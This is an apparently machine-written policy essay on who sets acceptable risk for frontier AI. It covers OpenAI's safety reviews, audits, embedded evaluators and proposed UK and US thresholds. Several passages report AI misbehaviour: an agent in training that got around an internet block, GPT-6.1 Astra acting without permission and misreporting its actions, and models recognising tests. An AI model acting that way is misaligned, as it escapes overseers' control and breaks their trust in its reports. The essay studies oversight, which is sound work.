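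OpenAI's decision rules are stricter than those in most developers' frameworks. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice-president, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should begin a plan to pause all affected runs.

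When each reviewer has a veto, the most cautious reviewer's limit becomes the effective risk limit. Suppose the three reviewers would privately accept yearly risks of 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000. A run can then proceed only if they estimate its risk at 1 in 5,000 or less. If the company replaced the most cautious reviewer with someone who would accept 1 in 500, the effective limit would loosen fivefold to 1 in 1,000 without any change to the written rules.

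### Reviews between stages

At each of the safety reviews, or transition criteria, that it described on 18 November 2026, OpenAI tests whether its protections are sufficient. The relevant evidence changes from one review to the next.

During research, OpenAI is less certain that the model will behave well, so it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring it. Employees who use the model for practical work may give it access to the internet, their Slack messages, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Isolation then offers less protection, so the review before internal use has to find good evidence about the model's behaviour and the controls around it. The review before public release has to consider many more users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

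It is less clear who makes the final decision. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. The word "may" makes it unclear when employees must consult the group. OpenAI's leadership can also reject the group's advice.

The test of whether protections are "sufficient" sets no numerical threshold. When OpenAI explained in September why Astra was safe enough to release, it published several test results showing that Astra had improved, but did not state which results would have stopped the release.

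OpenAI has published figures for how quickly it should respond to serious alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an August rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.

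That seems well outside the 30-minute rule, unless staff had first judged the alert harmless. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. According to IT Home, OpenAI has since built a system that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An outsider can check whether a company meets time limits like these, which can shorten an incident but don't make one less likely.

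### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said the model had failed to meet its safety and alignment standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when this might be unsafe, or misreported its actions.

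Very little is known about the threshold itself. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not name them. The coverage does not include the scores or the pass marks.

OpenAI may have used the performance of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as the standard. That would stop OpenAI from releasing steadily worse models, and regulators set the limit for Concorde in a similar way, by looking at aircraft already in service. But those regulators knew how often aircraft crashed. GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than a month, so its record could not show whether its level of risk was acceptable.

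OpenAI's decision to pull Astra 6.1 is evidence that a review can stop a product. OpenAI gave up a planned launch while its rival Anthropic had a very strong new model on sale. However, people dislike an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold Astra 6.1 back. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. A review would face a harder test with a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

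### Decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers have used similar language. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy of that year, since rewritten, which called for an "affirmative case" about models that pursue their own goals. The company had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to "acceptable levels". Google DeepMind had internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Both companies therefore asked insiders to make a judgement much like OpenAI's.

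In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies may have disagreed about the facts, since they had different models and safeguards. They may also have been willing to accept different amounts of risk. Without published limits, outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

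### Confirmation bias and weak evidence

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A public inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. Many of the people involved assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

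OpenAI's dissenting report is sensible because it gives someone the job of finding what the training team overlooked. But the dissenter still works for a company that wants the model to succeed, and is likely to share some of the team's assumptions. Thezvi would like more veto points, including the board and members of the technical staff, so that they aren't all at one level of management. He also worries about safety cases that rely on lists of risks, because they don't protect against a danger that nobody listed.

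The other main objection is that the evidence is too weak to support the top claim. The assumption in the third row of Alder's safety case is that the model behaves the same way outside tests. OpenAI's own measurements make this doubtful. Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* reports that OpenAI's newer and more advanced models are more likely to recognise that they are being tested.

A new model can also strengthen one kind of evidence in a safety case while weakening another. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing a first shared capability limit to focus on this problem.

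Outside testers can reach different results from the developer. Based on its own tests, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks. The tests were different, so both results may be correct, but a reviewer who saw only OpenAI's would have been too confident.

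Doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk that the argument estimates. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of Alder's four assumptions, and they hold or fail independently. The chance that all four hold is

0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.81

If they all hold, the yearly chance of a severe incident is 1 in 1,000. If any of them fails, suppose that it is 1 in 50. The reviewer's overall estimate is then

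0.81 × 0.001 + 0.19 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0046

or about 1 in 220, more than four times Alder's figure. Alder would still be within its limit of 1 in 100, but a developer with a limit of 1 in 500 would no longer be.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that the same evidence would be just as weak in any other document. A safety case at least shows where the weakness is, so people know which assumption to test next. This is a good reason to write a safety case, but not to approve a release while the important assumptions remain untested.

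### Two kinds of audit

An outside auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework (a compliance audit) or whether the framework is good enough, including its tests, its safeguards and the amount of risk it allows (an adequacy audit). If Alder and Birch both released their equally dangerous models, a compliance auditor would fail only Birch, just as SB 53 would penalise only Birch. An adequacy auditor would have to treat the two releases alike.

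In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, they must hire a third party each year to perform "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). According to the technology distributor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer.

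The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from documenting a process to showing that it works as intended. That is a substantial improvement on California's SB 53, which requires no audit. But a process can work as intended and still allow a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe.

Illinois law may leave some room for the second question. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, auditors must also look for "material gaps". An auditor could perhaps call Alder's lax limit a gap. Alder would then ask which standard its limit fails to meet, and the law contains no figure the auditor could cite.

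The other arrangements differ in who must be audited as well as in what the auditor looks at.

| Arrangement | Is an outside check compulsory? | Which question does it address? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Mainly compliance |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Neither directly: they regulate who may carry out audits |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No, the accord is voluntary | Unclear |
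| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No, a voluntary pledge | Either, if they really have the access employees have |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No, a voluntary pilot | Parts of the evidence for adequacy |

California's two laws could make audits more trustworthy, but a developer there can avoid the laws by not having an audit. The White House accord is harder to classify. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the company agreed in the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessor could check whether those controls match OpenAI's own policy, which would be a compliance audit, or whether they keep the risk low enough.

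An adequacy auditor can check a developer's risk estimate without a numerical limit. For example, the auditor could find that Alder's 200 hours of testing were too few, or that it had offered no evidence about how often an attack by the model would fail. Such findings might raise the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 80, which would exceed even Alder's own limit. If the auditor finds no fault with the estimate, however, there is no technical way to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. This could give auditors something to compare a developer's limit with, but the three companies would then be setting the standard for their own audits.

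### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward the model for working against OpenAI, that the model does not do so under strong tests, that it has not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These are sub-claims of the kind Alder needed. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during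 training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The pilot therefore has no compliance audit, and Transluce's work comes closest to an audit of adequacy. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second study in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. If that study goes ahead, outsiders might learn more about the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

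The assessors' access is also narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standard for such assessments exists yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

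Apollo has negotiated some protection for its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers may know that information is missing but not what it is.

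### Who pays the auditor

An auditor hired by a developer has a reason to keep that developer happy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage investments paid rating agencies to assess them, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many that later failed. The problem could be worse in AI, because so few companies build frontier models that losing one client might cost an auditor a third of its income.

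Suppose an auditor expects to earn $15 million from a developer over five years, and an honest but harsh report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. That report would cost the auditor $3 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and costing the auditor $20 million in lost reputation, its average cost is only $1 million. An honest auditor may still write the harsh report, but a firm that often does so will find it harder to stay in business.

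Illinois's ban on financial interests doesn't solve this, since the fee creates much the same incentive as owning shares. The prospect of a future deal can create it too. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence of its independence, but another assessor might hope for such an offer.

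Defenders of paid audits can point out that someone has to pay, and that a developer trying to reassure the public gains little from auditors with no reputation for honesty. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These measures help most when outsiders can eventually discover a bad audit. When a catastrophe might happen only once in centuries, an auditor could be lenient for a whole career without anyone finding out.

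A state could reduce the auditor's dependence on the developer by choosing the auditor and recovering the cost from all large developers. In the example, the developer could then no longer withhold the auditor's $15 million in response to a harsh report. The state would have to ensure that its auditors had enough expertise and access, and it would need its own safeguards against pressure from an industry it might want to attract.

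## Proposals for thresholds set by government

Auditors chosen and paid by a state would still need to know how much risk a developer may impose on the public. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and politicians in Britain and the United States proposed that government should decide at least part of this.

### A British committee wants ministers to choose

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. AI companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety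 and Security Bill*.

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, would supply technical evidence. A new regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause risky training and prohibit a release. The committee leaves the choice between Alder's limit of 1 in 100 and Birch's of 1 in 10,000 to ministers.

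In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the Home Office, Foreign Office, Cabinet Office and Ministry of Defence between them managed thresholds for harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. His own department did not set thresholds in areas that other departments were responsible for. In April he said the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Regulation at that point would do little about an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test.

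The nearest thing to a government reply came 12 days after the committee's report, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a group of senior MPs that he wanted countries to agree on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of developers, and public benefit. He hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. His four safeguards do not include a limit on risk. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that independent experts would check that developers are managing the risks. Those experts would need to know what level of risk counts as well managed.

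### The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act

One American bill does define acceptable risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, calls for enough mitigation to ensure that a frontier model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors must consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same figures for casualties and damage.

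This is an acceptance criterion, but it could be a very loose one. Suppose a severe incident would do $2 billion of harm on average, and Alder's model is worth $500 million a year to its users. At a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance, the expected harm is $2 million, so the model passes easily. It would continue to pass until the yearly chance reached

500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25

or 1 in 4. A cautious assessor might give a catastrophe more weight than its expected cost. The definition leaves room for that but does not say how much weight to give.

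The definition also lets a developer stop reducing risk once the benefits exceed the risk. If the yearly chance of harm were 1 in 10, a safeguard that halved it would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. A British employer would have to adopt that safeguard if it cost $1 million, but Alder would meet the bill's definition without it.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. At least every six months, the organisation would report on whether the developer's framework and safeguards are enough to meet the benefit test. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of such spending would need a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks, including any thresholds they had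 chosen.

A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers after examining their proposed metrics. In practice, those metrics might determine the acceptable level of risk. If two verifiers used different methods, Alder could hire the more lenient one. The under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved failed the benefit test, but might not learn of the failure until after an incident.

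The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible full House vote in December, as part of a larger package. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

### Anthropic's threshold for stopping a model

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would ask a federal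 judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* correctly observes that foreseeable damage of $900 million would fall below this bar. The bar limits only the power to stop a model in an emergency, and does not make damage below it lawful. The developer would still have to test the model, disclose its findings and submit to independent evaluation, and victims of a smaller incident could still sue under any laws that the bill left in force.

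The draft therefore does not determine whether Alder's risk is acceptable. Its figures describe severity, and the only limit on likelihood is the word "imminent". A harm with a steady 1 in 1,000 chance per year probably isn't imminent, so Alder could keep selling its model even though the possible harm is above the draft's severity threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a model without going to a judge first, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary found danger again. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which a court might read to include Alder's steady risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable"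 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic declined to comment on how lawmakers had received the draft, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. When Politico reported on the draft, it was a company's proposal, not a bill before Congress.

### A hazard scale and an outright ban

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 American proposal with no named author, would have federal agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. Federal examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal is a policy outline that Congress would still have to turn into law.

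The outline borrows from the biosafety levels that laboratories follow. Scientists can handle a harmless strain of bacteria on an open bench, but those who study Ebola need sealed rooms and suits with their own air supply. A laboratory usually knows which organism it has, but examiners would have to work out an AI model's level from tests, which may miss some of its abilities.

A hazard scale would replace developers' capability thresholds with public ones, so two companies could no longer put equally capable models in different categories. It would specify the safeguards but not how much risk may remain after they are applied. The agencies would have to judge that when they chose the safeguards, but they wouldn't have to publish a figure. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would give NIST a similar task, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for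 Frontier AI*.

Other politicians want "red lines", or absolute prohibitions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, but had not formally introduced it by mid-September. Their definition, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that could dominate humans. Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops such a system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

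A ban removes the need to decide how small a probability is acceptable, but people still have to agree on what it covers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. If the ban covers systems that are superhuman in only a few fields, it may include models already on sale. If it covers only systems that match people at everything, prosecutors may be able to prove a breach only after a company has built one.

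A banned use is easier to define than a threshold. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to prohibit subliminal techniques and inappropriate uses of profiling or biometric data, after a public consultation on the details, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. But a ban on uses would not stop a model from escaping during a test.

| Proposal | What the government would fix | Could Alder release its model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk? |
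|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | The acceptable level of risk | Only if ministers chose a level that allowed it |
| FRONTIER Act | A test comparing benefits with catastrophic risk | Probably, if the model is useful enough |
| Anthropic's draft | The conditions for an emergency suspension | Probably, because the risk is not imminent |
| Hazard scale | Danger levels and the safeguards for each | Yes, with the safeguards for its level |
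| Sanders–Casar plan | A ban on superintelligence | Yes, unless the model counts as superintelligence |

### Who should choose for the people at risk

Criminals might use Alder's model to attack a hospital. The hospital's patients have no say in Alder's limit, but they can at least vote against a government that sets a bad one. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries.

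However, a government can also set thresholds without involving the public. In June 2026 Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for examining models before release, and the White House later said it would keep the framework secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process with no published criteria. While officials were developing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Without a published threshold, the company could not know in advance what would trigger such an order, and voters could not dispute where the limit was.

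De Mooy recommends publishing the thresholds and keeping the detailed tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with published thresholds such as the length of an encryption key. Classifying the tests would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass them. The proposal would not help potential victims in other countries, who can't vote for the government that sets the threshold.

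### Competition between developers

A common minimum could also make safeguards less costly to keep. Suppose a safeguard costs each of two developers $10 million a year to run, and a developer that has it loses another $30 million of business to a rival that doesn't. The safeguard then costs $40 million for a developer that is the only one to keep it. If a law makes both developers keep it, neither loses customers to the other and each pays only $10 million.

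OpenAI's representative told the Commons committee that the company was "not racing to the bottom" and cited its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. That decision shows that a company can hold back a product despite competition. But OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and a legal minimum would limit how far it could reduce them.

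The minimum would have less effect on developers abroad. The Commons committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and that open-weight models are easy to adopt. Britain could stop a foreign company from selling an unsafe service to British customers, but it could not recall a model that people had already copied. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, but it does not want Britain to wait for one before acting at home.

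### Courts and liability

According to the hazard-scale proposal, a lack of common standards leaves examiners with nothing to enforce and courts with more uncertainty about liability. An adequacy auditor similarly has no common standard against which to judge Alder's limit of 1 in 100. With a public limit, the auditor could say that Alder's was too high.

Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Senator Josh Hawley prefers to make developers pay for the harm their products cause. Under strict liability, a court would not need to decide how much risk had been acceptable, because the developer would pay however careful it had been. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would count other people's losses as its own when deciding how long to test.

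Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is at most $100 million, so liability gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm. Liability could cover the more common harms, while a public limit covers those too large for any company to pay for.

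Senate negotiators have discussed a "duty of care", under which developers would have to show they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, carried by Ya Libnan, 2026). If Congress left the word undefined, judges would have to define it, as they might have under New York's original RAISE Act.

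### Thin evidence and outdated tests

The most serious objection to a public threshold is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, which is one side of the evidence dilemma. Attempts to calculate harm from cyberattacks, for example, depend heavily on guesswork. A government that chose a number now might block useful models or officially approve dangerous ones.

But weak evidence mainly affects the estimate of a model's risk. The public can decide that a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe per year is too high before anyone can measure that chance precisely. Whenever developers release a model, they also decide that its risk is acceptable, based on the same weak evidence.

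Uncertainty makes the burden of proof very important. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the evidence fits any risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The developer cannot release the model if it must prove that it meets the limit, but it can if the regulator must prove that it doesn't. A government that set a limit without assigning the burden of proof would therefore leave much of the decision open. In a hearing on an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to justify the order.

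Tests also go out of date. Fist and colleagues report that AI capabilities in cybersecurity double every five months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of

2<sup>12/5</sup> ≈ 5.3

between yearly reviews. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) argues that freezing rules in place won't work, and supports the FRONTIER Act because verifiers could improve their methods without a new law. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers NIST guidance, which is usually voluntary and which NIST continuously revises. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of statutes, but developers can ignore voluntary guidance when it becomes expensive. Legislators could set the limit on harm and let an agency update the tests.

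A law can make its own threshold hard to lower. The FRONTIER Act, for example, sets its scope threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and lets the under secretary raise that figure but not lower it. If better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with less computation, those models could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to act to cover them.

### Building to the limit

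Firms might also design their models to stay just below a threshold. If the threshold measures risk accurately, this is no worse than driving just below a speed limit. But if the threshold is a test score and strict safeguards apply at 50 per cent, a developer might adjust its model to score 49 per cent while leaving it about as dangerous. Several levels with gradually stricter safeguards would give developers less to gain from this, and unannounced or classified tests would make such adjustments harder.

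Careful developers might also relax their standards to the legal minimum. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a severe incident in a given year, and ten others each have a 1 in 100 chance. Together they would cause about one severe incident every ten years on average. If the government set a limit of 1 in 1,000 and all twenty moved to it, they would cause about one every fifty years. The public would be safer overall, even though half the developers had become ten times as dangerous. If all twenty had started at 1 in 10,000, moving to the limit would instead increase the public's risk tenfold.

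A government can reduce this danger by making clear that meeting the minimum is not a defence against negligence claims, and by allowing stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors aim this at laws such as SB 53. A single national rule is simpler for companies, but a weak one would also limit what states could require.

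### An outer limit with stricter levels inside it

A statute could set the highest risk that any developer may impose and let each one choose a stricter limit. If the outer limit were 1 in 1,000 per year, Alder would have to abandon its limit of 1 in 100, although its current model would just pass. Birch could keep its limit of 1 in 10,000, and a law like SB 53 could penalise it for breaking that commitment. Legislators could also require developers to reduce risk further below the outer limit where the cost is reasonable, as under Britain's ALARP principle.

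This arrangement would address most of the objections to a single public number. The outer limit could be fairly rough, since it would only need to rule out risks that almost nobody would defend. Developers could adjust their own levels as they learned more. They would still have to show that they were within the outer limit, which may be impossible for some models until the evidence improves.

Some thresholds could have milder consequences than a ban. Fist and colleagues suggest specifying in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A false alarm would do much less harm than one that stopped a product, so the government could act on weaker evidence. But Fist and colleagues are not certain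 that the benefits of slowing development this way would outweigh the downsides. A company might refuse the incentives if it expected to earn more from continuing.

Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. An outer limit would give officials a reason to act that early, because they could already compare a developer's estimated risk with the limit. The FRONTIER Act already defines how severe a catastrophe must be, using figures of 50 people and $1 billion. To turn that definition into a risk threshold, Congress would have to add the highest yearly probability of such a catastrophe that it would accept.
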